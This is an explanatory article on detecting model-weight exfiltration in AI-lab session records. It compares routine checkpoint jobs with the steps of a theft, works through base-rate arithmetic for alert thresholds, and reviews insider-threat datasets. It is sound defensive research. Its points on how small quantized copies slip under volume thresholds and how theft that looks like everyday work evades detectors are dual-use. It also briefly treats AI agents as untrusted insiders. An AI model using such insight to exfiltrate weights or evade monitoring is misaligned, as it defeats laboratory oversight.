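# Telling checkpoint debugging from weight theft in researcher session records

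## What checkpoint debugging and weight theft each leave in a session record

Weight theft, which security staff also call exfiltration, is the unauthorized removal of an AI model's weights from the control of the laboratory that trained it. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. A large model can have a trillion of them, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Theft is hard to recognize in large part because some of the people best placed to steal weights are the researchers who handle them every day. Debugging and stealing a model both involve loading, copying, converting and shrinking it.

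Laboratories store a model's weights in saved copies called checkpoints. Checkpoints saved during training usually contain much more than the weights. NVIDIA's *NeMo Distributed Checkpoint User Guide* lists weights, optimizer states and metadata, which the training software saves at intervals so that a run can recover from a failure. The optimizer state is a set of running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for every weight. It is needed to resume training but not to use the model.

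A tensor dump is an array of numbers that a researcher writes to disk to inspect. It may contain weights or gradients (which training uses to work out how to change each weight). It may also contain activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing a particular input, which are not enough to run the model.

A session record is the stored trace of a researcher's interactive work: commands, notebook cells (pieces of code run one at a time in a document), file and network events, and sometimes screen capture. Cluster operators also call a training job a "session", which can cause confusion because a lot of checkpoint traffic happens outside interactive work. Training software saves checkpoints on a timer, and schedulers restart failed jobs automatically. The session record will contain the command that launched the job, but the reads and writes that follow will appear, if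 anywhere, in the cluster and storage logs. Someone judging a session record will usually need those logs too.

### Why a copy is worth stealing

A large model's weights are the product of research, data and a great deal of computing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that a thief who copies them can replicate the model's capabilities without doing the research, and could also strip out the safeguards and redistribute the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites earlier experiments in which safeguards could be "removed with ease via finetuning", a short round of further training. A laboratory that serves a model through its own interface can refuse requests and cut off users, but it can't do either for a copy on someone else's machines, and it has no good way to confirm that anyone has deleted that copy.

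Some work seems to need direct access to the weights, so at a laboratory that does such work, access alone is weak evidence of theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls for laboratories that expect attack by the most capable states, lists training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (working out what a model's internal computations do) among the operations that require direct access. Laboratories can still keep some people away from the weights. Shah and colleagues want to limit the number of people who can access them unilaterally, by building interfaces through which researchers can do standard machine-learning work without touching the files.

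### The routine jobs, one by one

To steal weights, someone has to choose a checkpoint, read all of it, gather the pieces in one place, perhaps shrink the package, and send it somewhere the laboratory does not control. Each step has a counterpart in ordinary work. The table lists seven routine jobs. The sizes are for a model with one trillion weights, and the arithmetic is explained below. The lifetimes are estimates of how long each job needs the files, though in practice people keep them longer.

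| Job | What it writes | Size at one trillion parameters | Where the files go | How long the job needs them | Step of a theft it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming a run | New checkpoints, on a schedule | About 12 TB per save | The cluster's shared storage | Hours to months | Reading the whole model |
| Tracing a loss spike or NaN | One checkpoint set aside, plus dumps of gradients and activations | About 12 TB, plus gigabytes of dumps | Shared storage and the researcher's own directory | Days to weeks | Choosing a copy and putting it aside |
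| Comparing two implementations | Summaries as text, sometimes one file per tensor | A few GB to tens of GB | A directory the researcher names | Hours to days | Writing model data to a private place |
| Converting formats | A complete second copy of the weights | About 2 TB at 16 bits | Shared storage or a model registry | As long as someone uses that version | Gathering the pieces into one package |
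| Quantizing | A complete, smaller copy | About 0.5 TB at 4 bits | Shared storage, a registry, test machines | As long as someone uses that version | Shrinking the package |
| Caching activations | Activations from many layers | About 330 GB per 100,000 tokens | The interpretability team's storage | Weeks to months | Building up a large volume in an odd place |
| Moving a checkpoint for evaluation | A complete copy at a second site | 0.5 to 2 TB | Another cluster, perhaps a rented one | Until the tests finish | The transfer itself |

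Resuming a run is the heaviest of these, because large training runs fail often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) is an operations report on the 504-GPU cluster where the Korean company Upstage trained its Solar Open model. It counts 23 abnormal terminations in 1,294 hours of training, about one every 56 hours. The training software saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours during the main phase, which came to 523 saves of about 1.3 TB each over 55 days. A restarted job took a median of 31 minutes to read back the last checkpoint and training data. An automatic mechanism retried failed jobs after about 11 minutes, including at night and on weekends. A storage log might therefore show a complete read of the model at 3 a.m. under the name of a researcher who was asleep.

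These reads and writes follow a recognizable pattern. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), the documentation for a widely used saving tool, describes a checkpoint as many files, at least one per training process. On loading, each process tries to read only the portion it needs, so a resumed run looks like hundreds of processes on dozens of machines each reading a slice at the same time. A single process that reads every slice is doing some other job, which may still be legitimate. Checkpoints also go to fairly predictable places. The Solar Open cluster sent them over a dedicated storage network to shared storage. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that engineers training the Apertus model on the Alps supercomputer sent checkpoints to high-capacity disks and kept datasets and caches on separate, faster drives.

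The 523 checkpoints saved on the Solar Open cluster total roughly 680 TB, and storage use rose by about 510 TB over the same 55 days. If little else changed on those disks, about three quarters of the saved data was still there at the end. A directory full of old checkpoints is therefore normal, though it is also convenient for a thief.

The second job starts when training goes wrong, for example with a loss spike, which is a sudden rise in the training error that does not recover for some time, or a NaN ("not a number"), the value that software produces when a calculation breaks down. NaNs tend to spread until every output of the model is NaN. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) lists debugging unstable training and studying how a model evolves among the reasons for saving checkpoints. To find the cause, a researcher typically loads a checkpoint from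 before the trouble and steps forward with extra logging, dumping gradients and activations around the bad step. The researcher may also copy the damaged checkpoint to another directory to protect it from routine cleanup. In the record, this appears as someone reading several old checkpoints off schedule and putting one aside, possibly late in the evening. The best clue may be which checkpoint they put aside, because a debugger wants the one that broke, while a thief would presumably want the most finished version of the model.

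An engineer who rewrites a model in a new framework expects both versions to produce the same numbers. When they don't, the engineer runs one input through both and compares them layer by layer to find where they differ. Hugging Face's *Model debugging toolboxes* documents a tool for this in Transformers, the company's widely used model library. The tool follows one pass through the model and writes two text files. One gives the shape, mean, spread and extremes of each component's inputs and outputs, and the other adds the values themselves. By default it covers only the first and last layer. A setting makes it save each array as a separate file in SafeTensors, a format that developers also use to publish model weights. The AI chip maker Cerebras documents a similar utility that saves the outputs of every component in both the forward and the backward pass, so its files include gradients.

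An alarm based on file type would flag a lot of this work. The file names and the shapes of the arrays inside are more useful. The Hugging Face tool names each file after the component's place in the model and adds a suffix for inputs or outputs. In the documentation's example, one output has the shape 1 × 589 × 3,584, meaning one text, 589 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 3,584 values for each token. If one dimension of an array changes with the length of the input, the array holds activations, because a weight matrix has the same shape whatever the model reads. An investigator can check this in minutes if the files still exist. If the engineer has deleted them, the investigator has only the names, provided the record captured them.

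Format conversion is harder to distinguish from theft. Researchers convert checkpoints because the layout that suits training rarely suits other uses. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* reports hundreds to thousands of files in one checkpoint, each holding part of the model or optimizer state. A program that serves the model to users generally needs a compact set of files with only the weights. Researchers may also convert checkpoints when they change software versions, since PyTorch does not guarantee that one version can read what another saved. A conversion script may therefore open a thousand files, discard the optimizer state, and write a complete model at perhaps a sixth of the original size. PyTorch also documents an option for loading a checkpoint in a single process. The gathering step of a theft would produce nearly the same file events, so those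 events alone probably cannot distinguish the two.

Quantizing means storing each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, which loses some accuracy. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of six months of jobs at a datacenter called Acme, lists quantization among the techniques developers use to meet the cost and speed limits of deployment. Researchers often make several quantized copies of one checkpoint to see how much quality each loses. Each copy is a working model, and its smaller file is easier to steal.

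Caching activations is the reverse case, large and mostly harmless. Interpretability researchers run a lot of text through a model and save the activations from many layers, so they can analyze them for weeks without rerunning the model. The files are big, they accumulate outside the usual checkpoint directories, and the researcher reads them repeatedly. They contain no weights, so a laboratory that loses a cache has not lost the model. A laboratory may still reasonably restrict them, since they carry information about the model and the text it processed, which can be sensitive.

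The last job, moving a checkpoint to another cluster for evaluation, comes closest to theft because a complete model leaves its original location. In a published 2023 trace from one of the two Acme clusters, 31,293 of 32,500 logged tasks (96.3%) were inference tasks of the kind developers use to test checkpoints, and 1.7% were debugging tasks. The proportions at a frontier laboratory today may well differ. Each evaluation task has to load a checkpoint before it starts. Most of those loads stayed inside one datacenter, but Acme served its finished models from a separate cluster, so every model it released must have crossed a cluster boundary at least once.

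How unusual such a crossing looks depends on the laboratory's rules. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires machines with weight access to sit in isolated enclaves, and any transfer above an enclave's outbound bandwidth limit to travel on encrypted physical media. A 2 TB network copy to another site would be a violation at a laboratory that followed this standard, whatever the motive, but might be part of a routine evaluation run at one that rents capacity from several cloud providers.

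Ordinary work also produces many failures. About 40% of the jobs at Acme failed, and the failure statistics for the two clusters include 568 file-not-found errors and 104 model-loading errors, many of them within a few minutes of the start. A string of failed attempts to open a checkpoint may therefore be ordinary work rather than probing. There were only seven permission errors, but the number to expect depends heavily on how strictly a laboratory restricts its files.

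### What the sizes can and cannot settle

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters times the bytes for each. For one trillion parameters:

- At 16 bits (2 bytes), 10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 TB.
- At 4 bits (half a byte), 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 0.5 TB.
- As a 32-bit training checkpoint with the state of Adam, a common optimizer, 10¹² × 12 bytes = 12 TB. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, so each parameter takes 4 bytes for itself and 8 for the averages.

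*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* gives the same 12 bytes per parameter for optimizer states in mixed-precision training. That figure also roughly fits the Solar Open saves, since 1.3 TB would correspond to a model of about 108 billion parameters.

For activations, the size is the number of layers times the width (the count of values each layer passes on per token) times the number of tokens times the bytes per value. With 100 layers, a width of 16,384, 100,000 tokens and 16-bit values:

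100 × 16,384 × 100,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 328 GB, or about 330 GB.

That is two thirds the size of the complete 4-bit model. Each token adds about 3.3 MB, so the cache outgrows the 4-bit model (0.5 TB) at around 150,000 tokens, roughly one long novel, and the full 16-bit model at around 610,000. Interpretability projects can easily use far more text than that.

A threshold on data volume works poorly because the size of a stolen copy falls well within the range of normal work. A threshold high enough to ignore scheduled saves would miss a 4-bit copy, since a checkpoint at 12 bytes per parameter is 24 times the size of a 4-bit version of the same model. On the Solar Open cluster, assuming 12 bytes per parameter, a stolen 4-bit copy would have added less than 0.01% to the data written by the 523 saves. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 0.5 TB would also flag every save and most large activation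 caches.

Security guidance still often relies on data volume. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends watching for spikes in outbound traffic and for downloads from a model registry that are larger than routine metadata access would explain. This seems sensible for the deployed applications the paper covers, where a person has few reasons to download a whole model. In a research cluster, the download rule would flag every evaluation job that loads a model from the registry. The paper also suggests correlating privileged access to model files with unusual transfers to external storage, which suits a research cluster better because it takes into account where the data went.

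File size is most useful for ruling things out. A single 5 GB dump cannot contain a trillion weights, because that would leave only 0.04 bits for each. It could contain a small part of them or all of a much smaller model, so an investigator has to know which model the researcher had open before ruling out a full copy. Size can also support an innocent account. If a researcher claims to have cached activations for 100,000 tokens on the model above, the file should be about 330 GB, and a file of exactly 2 TB would need explaining.

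### Four explanations for the same record

Suppose a record shows that a researcher loaded a checkpoint at eleven at night, converted it, quantized it to 4 bits, and copied 0.5 TB to a storage address the security team doesn't recognize. This could be legitimate work, a careless breach of policy, a hijacked account, or deliberate theft. These explanations differ in why the copy was made, where it went, and who controls it afterwards.

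If the transfer is legitimate, it serves a task the laboratory wants done, such as testing whether the 4-bit version loses accuracy. The address belongs to another of the laboratory's clusters, perhaps a newly rented one that is not yet on the security team's list. The laboratory controls the copy throughout and can delete it.

In a careless breach, the researcher is still debugging but copies the weights somewhere unapproved. For example, if the approved cluster has a long queue, they might use a personal cloud account to finish a test by morning. The researcher then controls the account and the cloud provider controls the disks, so the laboratory depends on the goodwill of both. This counts as exfiltration, even though nobody meant any harm, because the weights have left the laboratory's control without authorization. Laboratories will want to treat it differently from theft, and probably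 should if they want researchers to report such breaches quickly. But the weights are at risk as soon as they are copied, because the personal account may be badly secured.

A hijacked account is one that an outsider operates with a real employee's stolen credentials, so the researcher named in the record had no purpose in the session. The intruder chooses the destination and controls the copy. Every line of the record still carries the employee's name, which makes this the case most likely to hurt an innocent person. Evidence about who was acting has to come from elsewhere, such as the machine that opened the connection or where the employee was that evening. Zhang and colleagues mix this case with insider access when they illustrate the latter with "a malicious insider using compromised credentials". It can also be unclear who acted when an AI agent works with a researcher's permissions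 and issues commands the researcher never typed, if the record does not separate the agent's commands from the person's. Shah and colleagues propose treating AI systems as untrusted insiders for roughly this reason.

In deliberate theft, the person named in the record did carry out the actions, and did so to get the model out of the laboratory, whether to sell it, take it to a new employer or pass it to a government. The thief, or whoever receives the files, controls the copy. The conversion and quantization need not differ from the legitimate case, and a thief may well run the same scripts.

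Destination is the easiest of these differences to establish, because a network event normally contains an address and an investigator can find out who owns it. The destination partly shows who controls the copy, but the investigator also has to find out who holds the credentials there and whether the laboratory can still delete the files. Purpose does not appear in a record, so the investigator has to infer it from what surrounds the copy, such as an experiment plan written beforehand, a colleague who was expecting the results, or an evaluation that ran on the copied model the next morning. This inference can be wrong in either direction, because people do real work without writing plans and a thief can have a real project too.

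An unknown destination is thus consistent with all four explanations, and the investigator's first task is to identify it. If the address belongs to the laboratory, theft becomes much less likely, though an intruder or an insider might be using an internal machine as a stopping point on the way out. If it belongs to the researcher personally, the explanation is mostly either carelessness or theft. Which one it is depends on the researcher's purpose, where the evidence is weakest. Honest sessions also vastly outnumber thefts, so an innocent explanation is much more likely before anyone looks at the details. The correct explanation can also change later with no new event in the record. A copy that a researcher carelessly left in a personal account in March becomes theft in June if the researcher resigns and decides to keep it.

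## Estimating false alarms and missed thefts before choosing a threshold

Honest sessions outnumber thefts so heavily that a detector can classify almost every session correctly and still raise alerts that are nearly all false. Most detectors give each session a score, and the security team picks a threshold above which it will investigate. A lower threshold catches more thefts but also puts more honest researchers under suspicion, so the team should estimate both false alarms and missed thefts before choosing a threshold. A laboratory can get most of the numbers for false alarms from its own logs, but missed thefts are harder to estimate because nobody has a list of them.

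### Bayes' rule in odds form

The calculation uses four quantities:

- The base rate is the share of all events that really are theft, before anyone looks at any signal.
- Recall is the share of thefts that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate events that the detector flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged events that really are theft.

People often confuse the last two. A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds as if 99.9% of alerts must be right, but it says nothing about precision until we know the base rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects them. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the number of thefts with the number of legitimate events:

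odds of theft after an alert = odds of theft before it × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

The term in brackets is the alert's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the alert appears in theft than in legitimate work. The same formula works for any signal, such as a transfer to an unknown address.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the rule with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The odds of illness are 1 to 9,999 before the test, and a positive result multiplies them by its likelihood ratio of 99 (0.99 ÷ 0.01). The odds are then about 1 to 101, so a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, which is the fallacy in the title.

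Axelsson then applied the rule to a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. He assumed that it produced a million log records a day and suffered two attempted intrusions, each touching about ten records. The prior odds that a record belonged to an intrusion were therefore about 1 to 50,000. A detector that caught every intrusion, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, would have a precision of 66%. If it caught 70% of intrusions, precision would fall slightly, to 58%. If the false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, precision would drop to about 2% even with perfect recall. The false-positive rate therefore matters much more than recall here, and he concluded that a useful detector would need a rate below about 1 in 100,000.

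Several of the detectors whose published results he reviewed had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than that, and he estimated that between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alerts would be real. Those detectors are long out of date, but the arithmetic still applies. His assumed base rate of two attempts a day may be reasonable for outsiders probing a network, but it is far higher than any laboratory would expect for model theft by its own staff.

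He also considered how many false alarms a person would tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills led him to think that most would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts were false. He acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments on security staff. The examples below still aim for half of alerts to be true, though a team that knows what to expect could probably work with a much smaller share.

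Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when a company logs millions of events a day. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Google has used since 2018 to find insiders by looking for access that doesn't fit a person's work. It gives the example of a company with 10 million logged events a day, where a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 alerts a day. Studies of insider-threat detectors often report rates of around 1%, which would produce 100,000.

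### A year of checkpoint copies

The following example applies the rule to weight theft. All the numbers are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to replace:

- A laboratory has 1,000 researchers, and each makes 20 checkpoint copies per working day, including those made by automatic jobs under their name. Over 250 working days that comes to 5 million copies a year.
- One theft happens each year, and it involves 10 of those copies.
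- The detector flags 80% of the copies that belong to a theft and 0.1% of the legitimate ones.

The detector would raise 8 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones, for a precision of 8 ÷ 5,008, or 0.16%. Even 100% recall would raise precision only to 0.2%. For half the alerts to be real, false alerts would have to fall from 5,000 to 8, which requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 600,000.

One analyst might be able to handle 5,000 alerts a year, which is 20 per working day at 20 minutes each. But all 8 true alerts come from the same theft, perhaps on the same afternoon, so the analyst would work through months of false alarms and then have to notice that these few alerts were different.

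### Judging a week of work at a time

A team can judge everything one researcher did in a week together, instead of judging each copy separately. If 1,000 researchers each work 50 weeks a year, there are 50,000 person-weeks. If one theft occurs that year and fits within one week, the prior odds of theft in any person-week are about 1 to 50,000. These odds are ten times higher than for a single copy, because all the legitimate copies a researcher makes in a week count as one event.

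Reaching even odds still takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 50,000. Likelihood ratios multiply when signals are independent, so three signals with ratios of about 37 each would be enough (37 × 37 × 37 ≈ 50,700). A signal has a ratio of 37 if, for example, it appears in 74% of thefts and 2% of legitimate weeks.

However, a team that insists on even odds will miss many thefts. The table shows the results with three such signals, depending on how many must appear before the team investigates.

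| Signals needed for an alert | Chance of catching a theft | False alerts per year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 41% | 0.4 | 50% |
| At least two | 83% | 59 | 1.4% |
| At least one | 98% | 2,940 | 0.03% |

Requiring all three gives the precision that Axelsson wanted but misses most thefts. Requiring two doubles the chance of catching a theft but produces roughly one false alert a week. A laboratory with a valuable model might well accept that rate, since a team can properly investigate one alert a week. However, up to 59 innocent researchers a year, about 6% of the staff, would come under some kind of investigation, so the first steps should be quiet and quick.

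These figures assume that the signals are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose the signals are a complete copy of the weights going to a new address, an unusually large outbound transfer, and a login from an unfamiliar machine. The first two tend to appear together in honest work, because moving a checkpoint to a newly rented cluster for evaluation produces both. Once the team has seen the first signal, the second adds little further evidence of theft.

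Suppose large transfers appear in 2% of all legitimate weeks but in half of the legitimate weeks in which a complete copy went to a new address. Suppose also that 90% of thefts with such a copy show a large transfer. The second signal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, instead of 37. The combined ratio for all three signals is 37 × 1.8 × 37, or about 2,500, which leaves the odds of theft at roughly 1 to 20. An investigator who multiplied the three original ratios would put the chance of theft at about 50% when it was under 5%.

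Correlation can also strengthen the evidence if signals occur together more often in thefts than in honest work, but the gain is small. A signal that appears in 74% of thefts can rise to at most 100%, which improves its likelihood ratio by a factor of 1.35. Correlation in honest work can raise the same signal from 2% to nearly 100%, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. The laboratory can account for this by counting how often signals occur together in its own plentiful records of honest weeks.

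### How often insiders steal research material

The weakest assumption in the example is one theft a year. Published figures on insiders tend to cover more than weight theft. Kantchelian and colleagues cite a survey in which the share of companies with between 20 and 41 insider incidents rose from 53% in 2018 to 67% in 2022, but those incidents include harm that employees caused unwittingly. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on simulating insiders, cites reports from security companies that over half of organizations have had an insider incident. These companies sell protection against insiders, so their figures call for some caution. To estimate a theft rate from these figures, we would need to know how many incidents were deliberate, how many involved research material, and how many people worked at each company.

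Incident records also leave out anything nobody noticed. Kantchelian and colleagues report that in its first weeks, Facade uncovered several serious malicious events that nobody at Google had suspected. They don't give the exact number or say whether any involved stolen research, but the finding suggests that counting known cases can underestimate the total.

The estimate of one theft a year among 1,000 researchers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Reaching even odds of theft takes a combined likelihood ratio of 5,000 if there are ten thefts a year, and 500,000 if there is one per decade. Under the rule that requires two signals, about 12% of alerts would be real at the higher rate and about 0.14% at the lower.

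The team gets 59 false alerts a year in both cases because they come from the legitimate weeks, so it can plan its workload without knowing how common theft is. But without that knowledge, it can't tell a researcher's manager how likely an alert is to be real, even to within a factor of ten.

### What random audits can show about missed thefts

When a detector raises no alerts, its owners learn almost nothing about thefts it may have missed. Axelsson showed that when intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, whatever the detector's recall. In the example above, a detector that never flagged anything would be right in 49,999 of 50,000 weeks.

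A laboratory can audit a random sample of sessions, flagged or not. Suppose auditors examine 300 sessions and find no theft. If 1% of all sessions were thefts, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The laboratory can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its sessions are thefts. The rule of three gives the 95% upper limit on the rate as about 3 ÷ n after n checks that find nothing, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

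A limit of 1% is nearly useless. If each person-week counts as one session, it would allow up to 500 thefts a year at our example laboratory. To bring the limit down to 1 in 50,000, the auditors would have to examine 150,000 sessions, which is every session at the laboratory for three years. This also assumes that they recognize every theft they examine. If they recognize only half, they need 300,000 sessions.

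Random audits are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If researchers copied weights to unapproved places in 2% of weeks, 300 audits of one week each would find about six cases. Random audits are therefore a sensible way to measure careless breaches, which are presumably more common than theft.

A team could also examine only the person-weeks in which someone sent a complete copy of a model, or the pieces of one, out of the laboratory, as anyone stealing a model over the network must do. If such transfers occurred in only 1% of person-weeks, there would be 500 cases a year, and auditors could check all of them at two per working day. This relies on the logs to record every route out of the laboratory, which is a substantial assumption.

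The rule of three is more useful for false alarms than for missed thefts, because legitimate events are plentiful. To show that a detector's false-positive rate is below 1 in 600,000, a laboratory needs about 1.8 million legitimate copies with no false alerts. Our example laboratory makes that many in a little over four months. It can run a new detector over old logs and count nearly every alert as false, after checking the alerts for real thefts.

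### Staged thefts

Real thefts are too rare to measure recall from, so a laboratory can have volunteers stage some. In a Google test that Kantchelian and colleagues describe, fifteen employees each spent two weeks looking for sensitive material outside their normal area of work. One of the four targets was AI research, including model weights. A security team that audited the ten most suspicious people each day, out of a workforce of more than 100,000, would have found three or four of the fifteen, assuming it recognized every attacker it audited.

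Four out of 15 is 27%, but the sample is too small to estimate recall precisely. The exact 95% interval runs from about 8% to 55%. For three out of 15, it runs from 4% to 48%. Both intervals are probably too narrow because they assume that the 15 attempts were independent, whereas up to four people worked on the same scenario and the organizers encouraged them to cooperate.

Estimating recall to within about 10 percentage points takes 75 to 100 independent staged thefts. At two weeks each, 100 would take one person about four years, though a staged theft of weights could be much shorter than Google's open-ended search. A detector that caught all 15 thefts in a small test could still be missing up to 18% of thefts. To show that it misses fewer than 5%, it would have to catch all of about 60.

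Recall also depends on what the volunteers do. Google's volunteers were exploring material unfamiliar to them, and Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect malicious access that looks like a person's everyday work. A researcher stealing the model they train every day would fit that description. Google's policy also forbids taking files out of the company, so the volunteers took none, and the test didn't measure whether Google would have noticed files leaving. A lab that wants to know how well it detects weight theft should have some of its own checkpoint engineers simulate one, including the transfer out of the lab, using a harmless file in place of the real weights.

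Google's test measured how many attackers a team would find with a fixed number of audits a day, which is useful for choosing a threshold. Published research seldom includes that number. Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, reviewed 131 studies of insider-threat detection and found that they rarely report how many alerts an analyst must review to find an insider.

### Why synthetic data can flatter a detector

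All 131 studies used the CERT dataset, a set of invented logs from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the company ExactData. It simulates 500 days of logons, emails, web visits, file transfers and removable-drive use at a large organization, with a few scripted insiders among the staff. Researchers like it because it has no privacy restrictions and they know exactly which users are guilty. But a good score on it is weak evidence of how well a detector would work at a real company.

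Part of the problem is the base rate. Nearly half of the studies used version 4.2, in which 70 of 1,000 users are insiders, while less than a quarter used version 6.2, in which 5 of 4,000 are. Jurišić and Tomičić call the result a "performance bubble". Newer datasets have the same problem. Chimera, Yu and colleagues' simulator, produced about 25 billion log entries, 5 billion of them from attacks. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 write log messages, 1% of which showed signs of an insider. They describe this share as reflecting real-world data.

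The table applies Bayes' rule to a hypothetical detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate at each of these base rates. The comparison is rough because the datasets count different things (users, messages, log entries).

| Data | Malicious share | Precision of the same detector |
|---|---|---|
| Chimera | 5 in 25 log entries | 95% |
| CERT version 4.2 | 70 in 1,000 users | 86% |
| Gelman and colleagues | 1 in 100 messages | 45% |
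| CERT version 6.2 | 5 in 4,000 users | 9% |
| The example laboratory | 1 in 50,000 person-weeks | 0.16% |

A reader can correct for the base rate if a study reports recall and the false-positive rate separately, but it is harder to correct for simulated honest behavior that is unrealistically tidy. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer (2013) explain how they made the CERT data. They say that they had no comparable real data and that their parameter choices were "largely ad hoc". The simulated data were far cleaner than the real data that their research program later used. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that real employees are more varied and less predictable than CERT's simulated ones, so a detector will probably raise more false alarms in a real company than its CERT score suggests. The gap could be especially wide at an AI laboratory, because the CERT logs have no equivalent of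 a training job that restarts itself at 3 a.m. and rereads the whole model.

The scripted thefts may also be too easy to detect. In one CERT scenario, a user starts logging in after hours, uses removable drives, uploads data to WikiLeaks and then leaves the organization. A detector that looks for late logins and removable drives will find this person, but only because the script included those signs. Glasser and Lindauer note that their data can confirm that a detector finds the heaviest users of removable drives, but can't show that such users are more likely to be malicious.

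Chimera was meant to be more realistic. Language models play 20 employees in each of three invented organizations. For a month they hold meetings, write emails and do project work, and some also carry out attacks. The researchers based the 15 types of attack on real cases. Five security experts rated samples of the logs for realism on a scale of 1 to 5. Chimera scored 4.20, CERT scored 1.78, and a third dataset, which recorded real people in a five-day competition, scored 4.25.

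Detectors did worse on the new data. Yu and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The detector that did best on CERT scored 0.955 there and between 0.79 and 0.82 on Chimera's three organizations. Detectors trained on CERT often flagged nearly everything as malicious when the researchers tried them on other data. A laboratory that buys a detector trained elsewhere risks the same problem.

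However, Chimera's scores still make detectors look better than they would be in practice. Yu and colleagues also report accuracy, the share of all test items classified correctly. For the detector that did best on CERT, the accuracy, precision and recall figures are consistent only if between a quarter and a half of the test items were malicious. These figures also imply a false-positive rate of roughly 2% on CERT. In a laboratory of 1,000 researchers, a 2% rate applied to each person's working day would produce about 5,000 false alerts a year. A detector can therefore have an F1 score of 0.955 and still be useless in practice.

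Simulated staff also have habits that come from the simulator. When Yu and colleagues used OpenAI models to play the employees, the average working day ended at 19:48. With DeepSeek models it ended at 22:47, apparently because the simulated employees got stuck refining the same documents. The accuracy of a detector that relied on working hours could therefore depend on which language model played the staff. Gelman and colleagues' test has a related weakness, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the log messages and was also one of the two models tested on finding the insiders in them.

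A laboratory could make a simulation more relevant by modeling its own work in it. In Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat*, Yu said that organizations can configure Chimera to match their own software and hierarchy, and run it without sharing any data. Simulated researchers could then convert, quantize and cache checkpoints. Their habits would still be guesses, though, and a laboratory with years of real logs doesn't need to guess how honest researchers work.

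The alternative is to add invented thefts to real activity. In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues started from fictional stories about malicious insiders and inserted the resulting activity into records of real users. With this method, a laboratory can measure the false-positive rate on its own researchers' behavior. The measured recall still depends on how well the writers imagined a thief, so it makes sense to have people who convert and move checkpoints for a living write some of the stories.

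## Building a baseline of normal research behaviour

A baseline describes normal behaviour so that a detector can compare new behaviour against it. A laboratory with years of logs has plenty of data to build one, but it has to decide whose behaviour counts as normal. It can compare a researcher with their own past behaviour, with colleagues who do similar work, or with the people who usually open the same files. This choice largely determines whom the detector can catch. An intruder with a stolen password will probably depart from the account owner's habits, but a researcher who steals the model they work on every day may fit all three baselines.

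### The researcher's own past

Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo, in *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research*, divide malicious insiders into masqueraders, who use a stolen identity, and traitors, who misuse their own access. A masquerader is unlikely to know how the victim normally works, so a record of the victim's habits can help expose them. A traitor's session may look normal because the usual person is at the keyboard. The survey rates profiles of a user's Unix commands as highly suitable for catching masqueraders, but low or medium for traitors. Ben Salem and colleagues present these ratings as their opinion and note that no formal study had tested them.

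Command profiles make many mistakes even when detecting masqueraders. The survey compares eleven methods on a widely used collection of commands from 70 people. Fifty of them serve as victims, with blocks of 100 commands typed by the other 20 inserted into their records. The methods missed between 24% and 66% of the inserted blocks and raised false alarms on between 1.3% and 7.7% of the victims' own blocks. Even at 1.3%, a researcher who typed 100 commands a day would set off about three false alarms a year. The test was also artificial, since the "intruders" were ordinary users doing their own work.

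The survey also describes an experiment with a different dataset, which recorded the flags and arguments typed after each command. Including them helped the method catch over 15% more of the masquerade blocks, but false alarms rose by about 21%. The overall trade-off was still better than with the bare commands. Arguments matter even more in checkpoint work because they contain the file path and the destination.

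Volume is simpler to profile than commands. The amount of data a researcher writes tends to vary by factors rather than by fixed amounts, so it makes sense to score it on a logarithmic scale:

score = (log₂ of today's volume − average log₂ of daily volume) ÷ standard deviation of log₂ daily volume

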